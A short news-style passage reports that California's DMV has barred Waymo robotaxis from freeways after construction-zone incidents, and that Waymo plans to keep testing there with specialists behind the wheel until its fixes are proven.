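After the ban, Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). California will lift the restriction only when the company shows that its corrections work. Part of the evidence for that will again have to come from driving in real traffic, this time with a person ready to take over.
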